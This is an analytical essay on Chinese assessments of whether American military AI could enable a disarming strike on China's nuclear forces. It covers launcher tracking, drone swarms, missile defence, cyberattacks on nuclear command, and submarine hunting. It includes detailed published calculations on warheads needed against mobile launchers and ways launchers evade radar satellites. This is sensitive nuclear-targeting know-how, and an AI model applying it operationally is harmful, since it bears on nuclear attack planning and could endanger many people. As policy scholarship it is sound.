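Part of the argument predates military AI. Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2018 that precise long-range conventional weapons, which Chinese specialists call "non-nuclear strategic weapons", could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Alex Lewis Richter, who describes Zhang's article in a 2025 survey for the Jamestown Foundation, traces the concern to advances in precision guidance and information networks after the Cold War. Another Chinese analyst argued in 2019 that the United States was getting better at detecting, tracking and attacking missiles, and that this weakened mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first.

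Although nuclear weapons destroy far more, a Chinese planner could worry about a conventional attack because it would put China in a harder position. If American nuclear weapons hit Chinese missile bases, China could reply with nuclear weapons without breaking its no-first-use pledge. If conventional missiles destroyed the same bases, China would have to break the pledge or accept the loss. American leaders might also find a conventional attack easier to order, because they would not be the first to use a nuclear weapon since 1945.

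Chinese authors already feared the weapons that AI would improve, so they could treat it as one more American advance in sensors and accuracy. They had little need to show that AI creates a new danger, which may explain why some of them give so little evidence about AI itself.

### Finding the launchers

AI can help find a launcher that no single sensor could identify by combining weak evidence from several sources. A satellite picture might show a long vehicle under trees, which could be a timber lorry. If a receiver also picks up a short military radio transmission from the same valley, and records of past exercises show that a missile brigade has used the road, the vehicle is likely to be a launcher. Software can look for such combinations over an area too large for any team of analysts to cover.

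Ding and Jiang expect AI to sort data of many kinds in this way and to pick out nuclear sites, silos and unusual activity. They support the claim with several American projects:

| American project | What Ding and Jiang report | How far it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors dropped by RQ-170 stealth drones | A system combines the data and keeps updating its picture of where mobile missiles are based and patrol | Closest to the Chinese fear, but the source is a 2015 article by two American scholars and predates most current AI |
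| Classified Pentagon AI projects | Reuters reported in 2018 that the military was using AI to predict nuclear missile launches | Shows that the Pentagon wants this ability, but the results are secret |
| University of Missouri image analysis | By 2017 researchers had trained software to find suspected Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite pictures | Prepared sites stay in one place, while mobile launchers move and hide |
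| Global Information Dominance Experiment | The Pentagon used AI to combine data and predict the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads | A series of trials, with no published score against Chinese forces |

These projects are good evidence that the United States has been working on the problem. They do not show what share of China's launchers American forces could locate at the same moment, and the first-strike argument depends on that share. Ding and Jiang write only that better surveillance may make China's missile bases and submarines easier to find and destroy, and they cite no test or estimate to support this. AI would add little against silos, which are already easy to find. It would make the most difference against road-mobile intercontinental launchers, DF-26s with a nuclear role, and submarines.

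Chinese analysts follow American military AI closely, and Yuan cites as an example Yang Nan's 2025 article on the subject in *Contemporary International Relations*. But they cannot tell from budgets, speeches and news reports whether a secret system works well or badly, so the first step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

### Striking before they move

A mobile launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives, so an attacker has to strike soon after finding it. Ding and Jiang expect AI to speed up the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. They cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that worked with the US military and cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They also point to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American plan to connect the sensors and combat units of every service.

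Faster American software can shorten the decision to strike, but not the missile's flight. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour needs about 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, during which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can go about 45 kilometres. Deciding 20 minutes sooner reduces the distance the launcher can travel between detection and impact by only 13 kilometres. The time saved matters much more if the weapon is already close to the launcher or can receive a new position in flight. The software's speed is therefore a threat mainly in combination with weapons that can reach or wait over the Chinese interior, and Chinese air defences would try to keep those weapons out.

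Much of the remaining evidence concerns American weapons in general. Ding and Jiang mention an unmanned naval tanker that refuelled a fighter in 2021, but a tanker extends a fighter's range whether or not software flies it. They also list a new warhead component that times the explosion more precisely. It could make a nuclear strike on silos more effective, but they don't describe it as using AI. They note that the B-21 bomber may fly without a crew, and say that an unmanned nuclear strike cannot be ruled out. This modernization would worry Chinese planners even if the United States had no AI.

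### Drone swarms

The most dramatic version of the conventional threat appeared in a July 2021 essay in *PLA Daily*. Richter reports that the essay warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and strike first against China's means of nuclear counterattack. An adversary could use them against missile launchers, command sites and early-warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase is a play on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

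A drone swarm could overwhelm a defence by outnumbering what it can shoot down. If a base can shoot down 50 drones before it runs out of ammunition and 200 arrive, 150 get through. AI would make such an attack much easier to run by letting the drones divide targets among themselves and keep operating when jamming cuts their links to a human operator.

Chinese sceptics doubt that drones could disable China's retaliatory forces. They argue that a drone's conventional warhead is ineffective against a reinforced silo, that drones have a shorter range than ballistic missiles, and that launchers in mountain caves and other remote places would be hard to reach. These objections are strong for silos and dispersed launchers but weaker for radars and antennas, which have to stand in the open to work and which a small explosive charge can disable.

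Distance is a less reliable protection than it was when the sceptics wrote in 2020. In June 2025 Ukraine hit Russian long-range bombers, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with small drones that trucks had carried close to the airfields. The bombers were parked in the open, so the attack is little guide to how missiles in tunnels would fare. But it showed that cheap conventional drones can damage part of a nuclear force deep inside a very large country. Damaging most of China's launchers at once would be a much bigger operation, and the Chinese writers who fear swarms do not explain how the United States would carry it out.

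### Stopping the missiles that survive

Li Bin writes in his Brookings essay that American missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than anything else. The worry began in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for defences that included weapons in space. It grew in the late 1990s, when the United States started developing ground-based and sea-based interceptors to protect its own territory. Washington replied to Chinese criticism by saying the system was defensive and not directed at China.

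The Trump administration's Golden Dome project has made that reply harder to believe. Guo Xiaobing of CICIR, whom Li cites, says that with this project the United States has for the first time publicly described its strategic missile defence as aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Chinese authors therefore have good reason to think that American defences are now partly directed at China.

AI could help missile defence most by telling real warheads from decoys. Suppose seven Chinese missiles survive a first strike and are launched, each with one warhead and four decoys, and the United States has enough interceptors to engage ten of the 35 objects. If the defence cannot tell warheads from decoys, it will engage two warheads on average, and the other five will get past. If software can reliably identify the warheads, the same interceptors can engage all seven. China could respond with better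 decoys, and it is hard to predict which side would gain because only a war would fully test the two systems against each other.

Ding and Jiang report that the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to this kind of task, as well as to testing and command. Their other example, Pathfinder, is much weaker. The two commands that defend North America use this AI system to analyse data from northern warning sensors. It has shown that it can detect and track small drones, and its operators hope to extend this to bombers and cruise missiles, but none of these targets resembles a ballistic missile warhead falling from space. The two examples support the claim that the United States is trying to improve its defences with AI, but not the claim that the improvement would let it stop a Chinese retaliation.

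### Whether Washington would think a first strike could work

Ding and Jiang reach the fourth step through theory. They argue that AI improves American weapons, weakens China's second strike and strengthens American defences, which shifts the balance between attack and defence in favour of the United States. They then apply the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera's thesis that war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, an article on intelligent weapons and international power, goes further and predicts that states with a lead in AI will be more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. Neither prediction rests on evidence that American leaders have considered a first strike because of AI.

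A president would need extraordinary confidence to order a disarming first strike. Suppose American forces have a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 Chinese launchers. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives, and a single missile can destroy a city. But a Chinese planner who used to count on ten surviving launchers would now expect one. Beijing could therefore reasonably feel much less secure even though Washington would still have strong reasons not to attack.

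The calculation treats the odds for each launcher as independent. In practice, one new kind of camouflage might hide dozens of launchers from the same software, or one advance in sensors might expose them. An American president could not be sure which had happened. This uncertainty should normally make an attack less attractive, though a leader who believed war was coming anyway might judge the risk differently.

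A first strike can also look feasible when it is not. Officers who trust a program's output too readily could tell the president that they have found 98 launchers when 30 of them are decoys. The Chinese argument applies whether or not American confidence is justified, and mistaken confidence might be more dangerous because it would lead to an attack and then to retaliation.

There is better evidence that the United States wants to limit what China could do to it. Li describes an American debate in which one side accepts China's ability to retaliate and the other favours "damage limitation", which means destroying or intercepting as much of China's retaliatory force as possible. American officials also worry that a China safe from nuclear attack would use its conventional forces more aggressively. Li says that these officials keep building the means to weaken China's retaliation while their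 experts talk about strategic stability, and that Chinese specialists notice the contradiction. He does not say that the officials are planning a first strike.

Some Americans share part of this concern. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in June 2026, makes a similar argument about the danger of one side falling behind, though it doesn't confirm the Chinese account of what Washington intends.

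### Preparing for an attack that may never come

China might still have to respond even if an American first strike is very unlikely. If Beijing prepares for a danger that turns out to be imaginary, it wastes money and alarms its neighbours. A cautious government will accept a good deal of both rather than ignore a real danger and risk losing its deterrent, because it would probably discover the loss only in a crisis, when it was too late to build another.

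The United States could promise that it is not using AI to hunt Chinese missiles, but it could not easily prove it. Ding and Jiang point out that arms inspectors have traditionally counted physical things such as missiles and launch sites. But AI weapons depend on software that can run in ordinary data centres, where inspectors would struggle to find it, let alone interpret it.

Ding and Jiang also cite Li Bin's observation, in his textbook on arms control, that governments arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the real one. They use it to explain why American secrecy could start an arms race. The observation applies equally to their own argument, because a Chinese official who assumes the worst about every secret American project will always find a reason to build more weapons. American officials who see this buildup can reason the same way. Ding and Jiang propose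 that China respond with mobility, concealment and better penetration of defences, together with talks on limits.

Yuan finds a similar argument elsewhere in the Chinese literature, that major powers will pursue the ability to locate and strike each other's strategic weapons even if they have no intention of striking first, because each suspects that the others will exploit any advantage. This is the most persuasive part of the Chinese case, since it does not depend on the United States having a working system or planning to attack. It supports the conclusion that China has reason to protect its forces, but it cannot be used to determine how much protection would be enough.

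### Cyberattack on nuclear command

An attacker could also block the order to fire the missiles instead of destroying them. To retaliate, China's leaders have to learn that an attack has happened, agree on a response, release warheads from storage and reach the missile brigades. They would do this through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which use computers, and Chinese authors fear that AI will help an enemy break into them.

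Richter describes the cyberattacks that Chinese strategists have in mind. AI agents could search a target's systems for weaknesses far faster than human hackers, including flaws the owner does not yet know about. Malicious software could rewrite its own code to escape detection. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2021 that such an attack could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that it would increase the pressure to use them in a crisis. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, warn its leaders and work out who was responsible. The danger would be greatest for a country with a launch-on-warning posture, which has only minutes to decide whether to launch.

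Some Chinese authors worry about "smart intrusions" by terrorists or other third parties who want two nuclear powers to fight. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on AI in American military strategy, Liu and Li (2024) expect AI to reduce the value of nuclear deterrence because AI is hard to trace and spreads easily. Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, and a country that cannot identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong party.

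Chinese experts point to the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons program with cyberattacks, and think China could face something similar. These attempts are evidence that Washington is willing to attack a nuclear program through its computers. They are weaker evidence that it could disable the command network of a deployed Chinese force, which would be better protected and which China would defend much more urgently in a crisis.

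Later events have supported the claim about AI's abilities. The Chinese articles date from 2020 and 2021, when an AI agent that could break into a network by itself was mostly a prediction. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since done this to other companies during tests. Nobody has publicly shown that such a model could enter China's nuclear command system, parts of which may not be connected to the internet. If so, an attacker would need another way into those parts, such as a bribed technician or equipment altered before delivery, and AI would help less with that.

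China can also use AI to search its own networks for weaknesses and signs of intrusion, and some Chinese authors foresee a race in which each side keeps finding flaws in the other's systems while repairing its own. Writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommend spare communication links and network layouts that are harder for outsiders to predict or map. Spare links help protect against paralysis because an attacker has to cut all of them, but they also give an intruder more places to enter.

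Li reports that some Chinese scholars particularly worry about the opposite failure, in which a cyberattack on nuclear command could lead to misjudgments and then to an unintended launch. He thinks nuclear powers share an interest in restraint because they would all suffer from such a launch, and he says China and the United States have discussed the issue constructively. Ding and Jiang propose that the two countries agree not to mount adversarial attacks on AI in each other's nuclear systems. But either government could secretly break the agreement, and the other might mistake intelligence gathering in its network for preparation to disable it.

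### When a conventional strike looks like disarmament

Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces could lead to nuclear escalation even if the United States does not want to disarm China. It can involve missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and, as Yuan notes, shared bases and command networks.

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, American aircraft destroy a command post because it directs conventional missiles against American ships. The Americans do not know that it also relays orders to a nuclear brigade, and Beijing loses contact with the brigade. An hour later, American missiles destroy several DF-26 launchers, two of which had nuclear missions. The American commander is trying to protect a fleet, but to Chinese leaders these losses could look like the start of a disarming strike. If they wait, they may have nothing left to fire. Strategists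 call this the "use it or lose it" dilemma.

AI could make the dilemma worse by increasing the number of launchers that American forces can hit in a night. It may also fail to identify a target's nuclear role. Ding and Jiang warn that an AI system may be unable to tell a conventional attack from an attack on nuclear facilities, because some facilities have both conventional and nuclear uses. This warning could apply to Chinese systems as well as American ones. If Chinese officers already believe that American AI can find their missiles, they will be quicker to interpret the loss of a few launchers as the start of a larger attack.

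There is little evidence that Chinese authors hold this view in detail. Yuan writes that specific Chinese views on entanglement and military AI are limited, and he supports his account of the "use it or lose it" dilemma with work by American researchers. According to Yuan, Chinese thinking on entanglement also covers the benefits and risks of China striking first at American satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide whether China was trying to blind its conventional forces or its nuclear warning system.

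China usually stores warheads away from its missiles, which gives some protection against a hasty launch. But in a serious crisis, Chinese leaders who feared disarmament would want to move warheads to the missile brigades early, while the roads and command links still worked. Better American surveillance would be more likely to notice the convoys, and an American commander could not easily tell whether China was protecting its deterrent or preparing to use it.

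## The view that China's mobile missiles would survive

Not every Chinese specialist expects AI to expose the missiles. A 2020 article in the *Journal of International Studies*, which Richter summarizes for the Jamestown Foundation, gives three reasons to doubt the threat from drone swarms: their short range, their small warheads and their difficulty in reaching mountain caves.

These objections apply to conventional weapons. An attacker willing to use nuclear ones would not need to fly a drone into a valley. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, simulates an American strike on Chinese silos with submarine-launched nuclear warheads and concludes that China should not currently expect any silo to survive. Confidence that China could retaliate from land therefore has to rest mainly on its 100 to 140 road-mobile intercontinental launchers.

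Some Chinese statements express that confidence without explaining it. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (2020) reports a former PLA senior colonel's claim that two decades of work on land and at sea had made China able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A retired officer has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, because a deterrent works only if the opponent believes in it. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), an American survey, Chinese texts describe the relationship with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability", meaning that American forces are stronger but neither side can prevent the other's retaliation. The same texts say this stability lasts only while nobody undermines it, as better American sensors might.

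### What Cai Cuihong thought feasible

In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a 2019 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts that autonomous systems and combined sensors could make nuclear forces much less survivable. She thinks China and Russia have the most to lose because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles. But she says automatic target recognition, sensor integration and signal processing remain "extremely difficult" to develop.

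Signal processing has to separate a faint radar echo from the reflections of hills, walls and moving branches. Target recognition has to distinguish a launcher from a petrol tanker. Sensor integration has to establish whether the vehicle in a radar image taken at 10:05 is the one whose radio another satellite detected at 10:20, ten kilometres away. A mistake at any of these steps can send the weapon to the wrong place.

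Cai gives no test results and does not suggest that the difficulty will last. She cites a RAND Corporation report that says AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, so her technical doubts are less persuasive now. The sceptics have a better argument, which is that launchers take time to reach and terrain hides them. Some of this can be calculated.

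### How quickly a sighting goes stale

If a launcher drives at speed v for time t after a satellite loses sight of it, it can be anywhere within a distance vt of its last known position, which gives a search area of πv²t². At 40 kilometres an hour, the area is about 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes and sixteen times larger, about 5,027 square kilometres, after an hour. These are upper limits, because roads bend and terrain blocks some routes.

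In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) used this geometry to examine whether the DF-31, then China's new road-mobile intercontinental missile, could survive by driving away. From published photographs, he estimated that the loaded launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. He suspected that China had accepted a shorter range and less explosive power to make the missile small enough for those roads.

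Li assumed that China had 20 launchers, all of them already moving, and no system to warn of an attack. He also assumed that the United States knew where each one was when it fired. A submarine-launched warhead takes 14 minutes to fly 4,000 kilometres, and a 100-kiloton explosion destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. The attacker has to cover only the roads the launcher could have reached. China then had an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, so the number of warheads needed for one launcher is:

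n = 0.17πR² / 2r

Here R is the distance the launcher can drive in 14 minutes and r is the distance at which the warhead destroys it. If the roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole circle, the number rises to πR² / 2r².

If a launcher is moving at 20 kilometres an hour, two to four warheads are enough to destroy it. At 40 kilometres an hour it takes 8 to 16, and at 90, which would be technically challenging for such a vehicle, it takes 40 to 80. The United States had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines, enough to use 80 against each of 20 launchers. Li concluded that mobility alone could not give China a credible deterrent if the United States could locate the launchers.

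The force has grown since then. At 40 kilometres an hour, Li's formulas give between 800 and 2,240 warheads for 100 to 140 launchers, which would use up a large part of the American arsenal. The age of the last sighting matters even more. Li's formulas give these results for one launcher at 40 kilometres an hour if the attacker's information is already out of date when the missiles leave:

| Age of the sighting at launch | Area the launcher could be in at impact | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, dense roads |
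|---|---|---|---|
| None | 274 km² | 8 | 16 |
| 15 minutes | 1,174 km² | 35 | 71 |
| 46 minutes | 5,027 km² | 149 | 304 |

If its sightings were 15 minutes old, an attacker would need between 3,500 and 7,100 warheads to destroy 100 launchers. Li counted 3,066 on all American submarines and land-based missiles combined, too few to destroy the launchers by numbers alone. An attacker that could watch the launchers continuously could destroy them.

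A conventional weapon needs even more recent information. It has to land within metres of the launcher, so someone must keep sending it the launcher's latest position until it arrives.

### Keeping a launcher in view

Li's second calculation dealt with a proposed American network of 21 radar satellites, orbiting at 1,000 kilometres. Radar works at night and through cloud. In one mode, a satellite produces a detailed still image, useful for finding parked vehicles. In another, it detects moving vehicles, because movement towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo. Li concentrated on the second mode and looked for ways a launcher driving at 20 kilometres an hour could avoid detection.

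A mobile launcher can avoid detection by radar satellites by driving beside something tall. Three-storey buildings next to the road hide it from any satellite on that side less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar's moving-target mode also fails when the satellite is more than 70 degrees up, because the echo from the ground overwhelms it. Li estimated the chance of detection at less than a quarter on such a road, slightly more than a quarter beside hillsides with a 45-degree slope, and almost zero on a road with trees on both sides.

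The radar also loses track of the launcher when the launcher drives across the satellite's line of sight, because it is then moving neither towards the radar nor away from it. Li calculated that each gap would last between 36 and 100 seconds, long enough for the launcher to drive 200 to 560 metres. Almost every turn causes such a gap. On an empty road the radar would pick up the launcher again, but after a turn at a busy junction it could not distinguish the launcher from other vehicles.

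China could also make the launcher harder for radar to see. Li proposed covering it with a flat-sided cabinet that would reflect most of the radar beam away from the satellite. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar, and Li assumed 10 square metres for a launcher without the cabinet. If the cabinet reduced that to 2 square metres, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. It would need 200 at 0.2 square metres and 2,139 at 0.01, Li's theoretical limit.

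Li concluded that the network could not follow Chinese launchers continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. He recommended that China move a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, instead of waiting for a crisis. In peacetime, the crew knows roughly where the satellites are and can choose its day and route, while in a war it may have to leave at noon on whatever road is still open.

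A launcher also has to stop to fire. Li cites a report of one Chinese exercise in which 27 minutes passed between the start of preparation and the launch. Newer missiles may need less time, but a launcher that stood in the open for that long would be vulnerable to a warhead with a 14-minute flight if the attacker spotted it and fired within the first 13 minutes.

### What cheaper satellites change

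Li thought a network of 200 radar satellites would cost too much. An earlier American plan for 24 radar satellites, which Congress ended in 2000, put their average cost at about $100 million. *Constellation Design of Remote Sensing Small Satellite for Infrastructure Monitoring in India* (Sah, Srivastava and Das, 2021) describes a 70-kilogram radar satellite that would cost about $0.75 million to develop. At that price, even 2,139 satellites would cost about $1.6 billion.

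The comparison is too favourable to the small satellites. Sah and his co-authors designed them to photograph Indian infrastructure in strips about ten kilometres wide, and they could not do the work of the powerful radars in Li's calculation. But cost is no longer a safe reason to expect the United States to have too few satellites. Having more satellites also helps with blocked views, because one satellite can see along a street while buildings block another's view. It helps much less with thick tree cover and not at all with tunnels.

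In the Indian design, a satellite passes over a given place every 15 to 35 minutes on average. Between passes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 to 23 kilometres in any direction. To search that whole area, the satellites would have to photograph two to five strips side by side. The average response time is longer, at 25 to 120 minutes. This network could check whether launchers had left their base, but it could not track them continuously, as a strike would require.

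Satellites that take still pictures and satellites that detect movement also have different blind spots. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research plan on this subject, argues that analysts have overestimated space-based radar by ignoring the limits of each mode. One mode detects only moving targets, and another has a narrow field of view. If a launcher kept stopping and starting, radar operators would have to switch between modes, and they might look in the wrong place after each switch.

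The opposing view has gained ground too. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), argued that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian military analysts have become alarmed about commercial radar satellites, which can see through cloud and undercut Russia's traditional camouflage. Any army that relies on nets and bad weather to hide its vehicles could face the same problem. Russian military thinkers now regard such satellites as legitimate targets. China could also blind some of them in a war, but attacking satellites might convince Washington that a nuclear launch was coming.

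### Launchers that have not left the garage

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger pimpale, points to a gap in the sceptics' case. China keeps its mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker who strikes without warning does not have to track them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026) estimates that there are about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a newer intercontinental missile, by counting garages at a handful of bases. A few warheads on each base could destroy most of the launchers. In the essay's scenario, weapons fired from submarines near the coast or from orbit arrive in under ten minutes, while Chinese leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

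Li avoids this problem by assuming that the launchers are already on the road. That is reasonable for a crisis over Taiwan, because China would expect trouble and disperse them. A surprise attack outside a crisis would be easier to carry out, but a president would have much less reason to order one. The greatest danger may come early in a crisis, when an attack has become imaginable but Beijing has not yet sent the launchers out, perhaps because it fears that moving them would look like preparation for war.

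The essay predicts that satellites and image analysis will find most of the launchers after they disperse, though it concedes that the defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Its larger claim is that AI will matter most in engineering, by making satellites, interceptors and accurate weapons much cheaper to design and build. This is a different danger from the one most of the Chinese authors discuss, which is AI that interprets images. A country that could suddenly afford thousands of radar satellites would overcome several of Li's obstacles without any advance in image recognition.

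The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires about 100,000 interceptors in space to stop the missiles that survive. AI has automated programming sooner than the essay assumes, but factories and rocket launches have not sped up as much. China would also be able to see a constellation of that size for years before it was complete.

### Deceiving the software

If an attacker relies on AI to recognize launchers, the defender can try to deceive the AI. The 2021 *PLA Daily* essay on drone swarms, which Richter describes for the Jamestown Foundation, also warned that an opponent who knows how a model weighs information can make it produce a wrong conclusion by exposing some facts and hiding others. Another Chinese author argued that AI would be unreliable in nuclear matters because there is so little good data to train it on. Both warnings concerned AI that helps commanders make nuclear decisions,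 but they apply equally well to American software that looks for Chinese missiles.

China could, for example, spend several years sending mock launchers out of the same base under the same kind of netting, in view of satellites. The software would learn to associate Chinese missiles with that pattern. In a crisis the real launchers could leave by a different gate, disguised as container lorries. Li's flat-sided cabinet might also help with the disguise, since it would hide the missile's outline from a camera as well as reduce the radar echo.

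Decoys increase the number of targets. If 50 launchers travel with 150 convincing decoys, the attacker has to destroy 200 vehicles. A wooden missile on an old lorry might fool a camera, but it would look wrong on radar and in infrared, and AI is good at noticing when different sensors disagree. A convincing decoy therefore needs the right shape, weight, heat and radio traffic, and probably an escort, though it would still cost far less than a nuclear missile.

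American engineers can retrain their software once they know that a disguise has fooled it, but finding out is difficult. Someone can correct software that mistakes a dog for a cat by looking at the picture, whereas the engineers cannot inspect a vehicle in Gansu up close to check whether it is a launcher. The system could therefore repeat the same mistake for years without anyone in Washington noticing.

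### Ordinary lorries

Even without deception, the software would raise many false alarms, because harmless vehicles greatly outnumber launchers. Suppose 50 launchers share the roads with 100,000 heavy lorries. If the software recognizes 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, it will flag about 48 launchers and 100 lorries, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. At 8 to 16 warheads per target, striking all 148 would take 1,184 to 2,368 warheads.

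The operators could make the software stricter. If it then mistakes one lorry in ten thousand for a launcher but recognizes only 80 per cent of the launchers, the false alarms fall to ten, but ten launchers escape. A missed launcher can destroy a city, while a false alarm uses up some of the attacker's warheads, so a government determined to strike would probably accept the false alarms. The attack would still be possible, but hitting the misidentified lorries would make it larger and kill a great many people on ordinary roads, which might make a president hesitate.

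A second sensor could eliminate many of the false alarms, but if the check takes 15 minutes, the real launchers will have moved up to ten kilometres. The attacker does better by following each launcher from the gate of its garrison, because it then already knows what the vehicle is. But if the attacker loses track of a launcher in a tunnel or at a busy junction, it must again distinguish the launcher from many other heavy vehicles.

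### Destroying all fifty

Suppose the attacker overcomes these problems well enough to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying every launcher is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, and on average 2.5 launchers would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

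The results would probably not be independent, since one disguise could hide many launchers at once. Correlation of this kind changes the odds a good deal even if the average stays the same. In each of these cases, the attacker destroys 95 per cent of the launchers on average:

| How the results are related | Chance of destroying all 50 | If the attack falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher is an independent 95 per cent chance | 8 per cent | Usually one to five survive |
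| Nine times in ten the method works well (99 per cent per launcher), otherwise badly (59 per cent) | 54 per cent | Usually one or two survive, but about 20 do if the method works badly |
| The method finds every launcher or none | 95 per cent | All 50 survive |

Correlated results make complete success more likely and failure much worse. This weakens the sceptics' argument somewhat, because the 8 per cent figure assumes that the results are independent. But the attacker cannot know beforehand which row of the table applies to its system. Tests against American lorries in Nevada would not show how the software handles a Chinese disguise that nobody has seen.

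A handful of surviving launchers may not be enough for China, because US missile defences could intercept their warheads. In the essay on counterforce, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If three Chinese missiles survive with one warhead each, the defence can fire 14 interceptors at each warhead and will, in theory, almost certainly stop them all. If 20 survive, it can fire only two at each, and about four warheads get through. Decoys would help more warheads get through.

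### How many survivors are enough

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China's actual forces could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation had been "far from assured" and remained so. The results show that China relied for decades on a deterrent that might have failed, but they do not cover the present force, because the last case predates the DF-41 and the new silo fields.

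Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low, not that China was defenceless. He had earlier described the thinking behind that standard, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, as "first strike uncertainty". China has to leave an attacker with enough doubt about destroying all its missiles to deter an attack, but does not have to be sure that the missiles would survive.

This explains part of the disagreement among Chinese authors. An average of 2.5 surviving launchers is alarming to someone who wants assured retaliation, especially since American interceptors could stop the missiles they fire. Someone who thinks like Wu would consider an attacker with an 8 per cent chance of complete success already deterred. The two could agree on every fact about American satellites and still draw opposite conclusions about AI. Wu's standard fails, however, if an American president puts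 too much faith in a tracking system.

Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, also rates the risk that a major conventional war would turn nuclear by accident as "extremely low", partly because of how well China's nuclear forces could survive. This is compatible with his doubts about retaliation. A force that might not survive an all-out nuclear strike could still survive conventional attacks on other targets largely intact, so its commanders would feel little pressure to use it before it was destroyed. Wu adds that both sides must plan with restraint to keep the risk low.

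If Chinese leaders lose confidence in their mobile missiles, they may handle them more dangerously, even if the missiles would in fact survive an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more a state trusts its second strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. In 2007, Li wrote that as long as China's leaders think they can hide the launchers, they can move them without warheads. If American claims about tracking convinced them otherwise, he warned, they might start sending the launchers out with nuclear warheads on board.

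## Whether AI changes the hunt for submarines

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so anyone hunting a submarine mostly has to listen for it. AI can help by picking out a faint engine sound from the noise of the sea and by steering the drones that carry the microphones. Chinese specialists disagree about how much difference this makes to China's ballistic missile submarines, which were already the weakest part of its nuclear force.

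### Few submarines in watched waters

Richter's survey for the Jamestown Foundation cites a December 2024 article in *Theory and Practice of International Relations* by an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing. The expert says researchers are studying what AI could do to missile submarines because China has few of them and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. China has six and the United States has 14. Britain and France manage with only four each, but theirs are quieter and sail straight into the Atlantic.

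China also keeps few of its six missile submarines at sea. Kristensen and colleagues think at least one is at sea intermittently, so in peacetime an opponent may have only one to follow. If the opponent sank that one at the start of a war, China would have no nuclear missiles at sea until another submarine left port.

Geography makes Chinese submarines easier to find. To reach the open Pacific from Hainan, a submarine has to pass between islands that belong mostly to American allies and partners. Stefanick (2025) writes that Chinese and Russian submarines can be watched as they leave their bases, so neither country can count on the United States having to search the ocean at length. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track Chinese missile submarines as if they were fully armed. A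 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016), which drew on Chinese sources, listed the submarines' noise and the unfavourable seas around China as challenges to their survival.

China could keep its submarines close to home, but even its newest submarine-launched missile can't reach Washington from there. To threaten the city, a submarine would have to sail past north-east Japan.

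### Drones at the straits

In the Chinese argument that Richter describes, AI makes underwater drones useful against such submarines. The drones are fairly cheap, so a navy could station large numbers of them at the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas. A drone that identified a submarine could follow it, keep it out of certain waters or attack it. The navy might not need to sink the submarine, because a captain who hears drones waiting in a strait may turn back, leaving the submarine's missiles out of range of their targets and useless as a deterrent.

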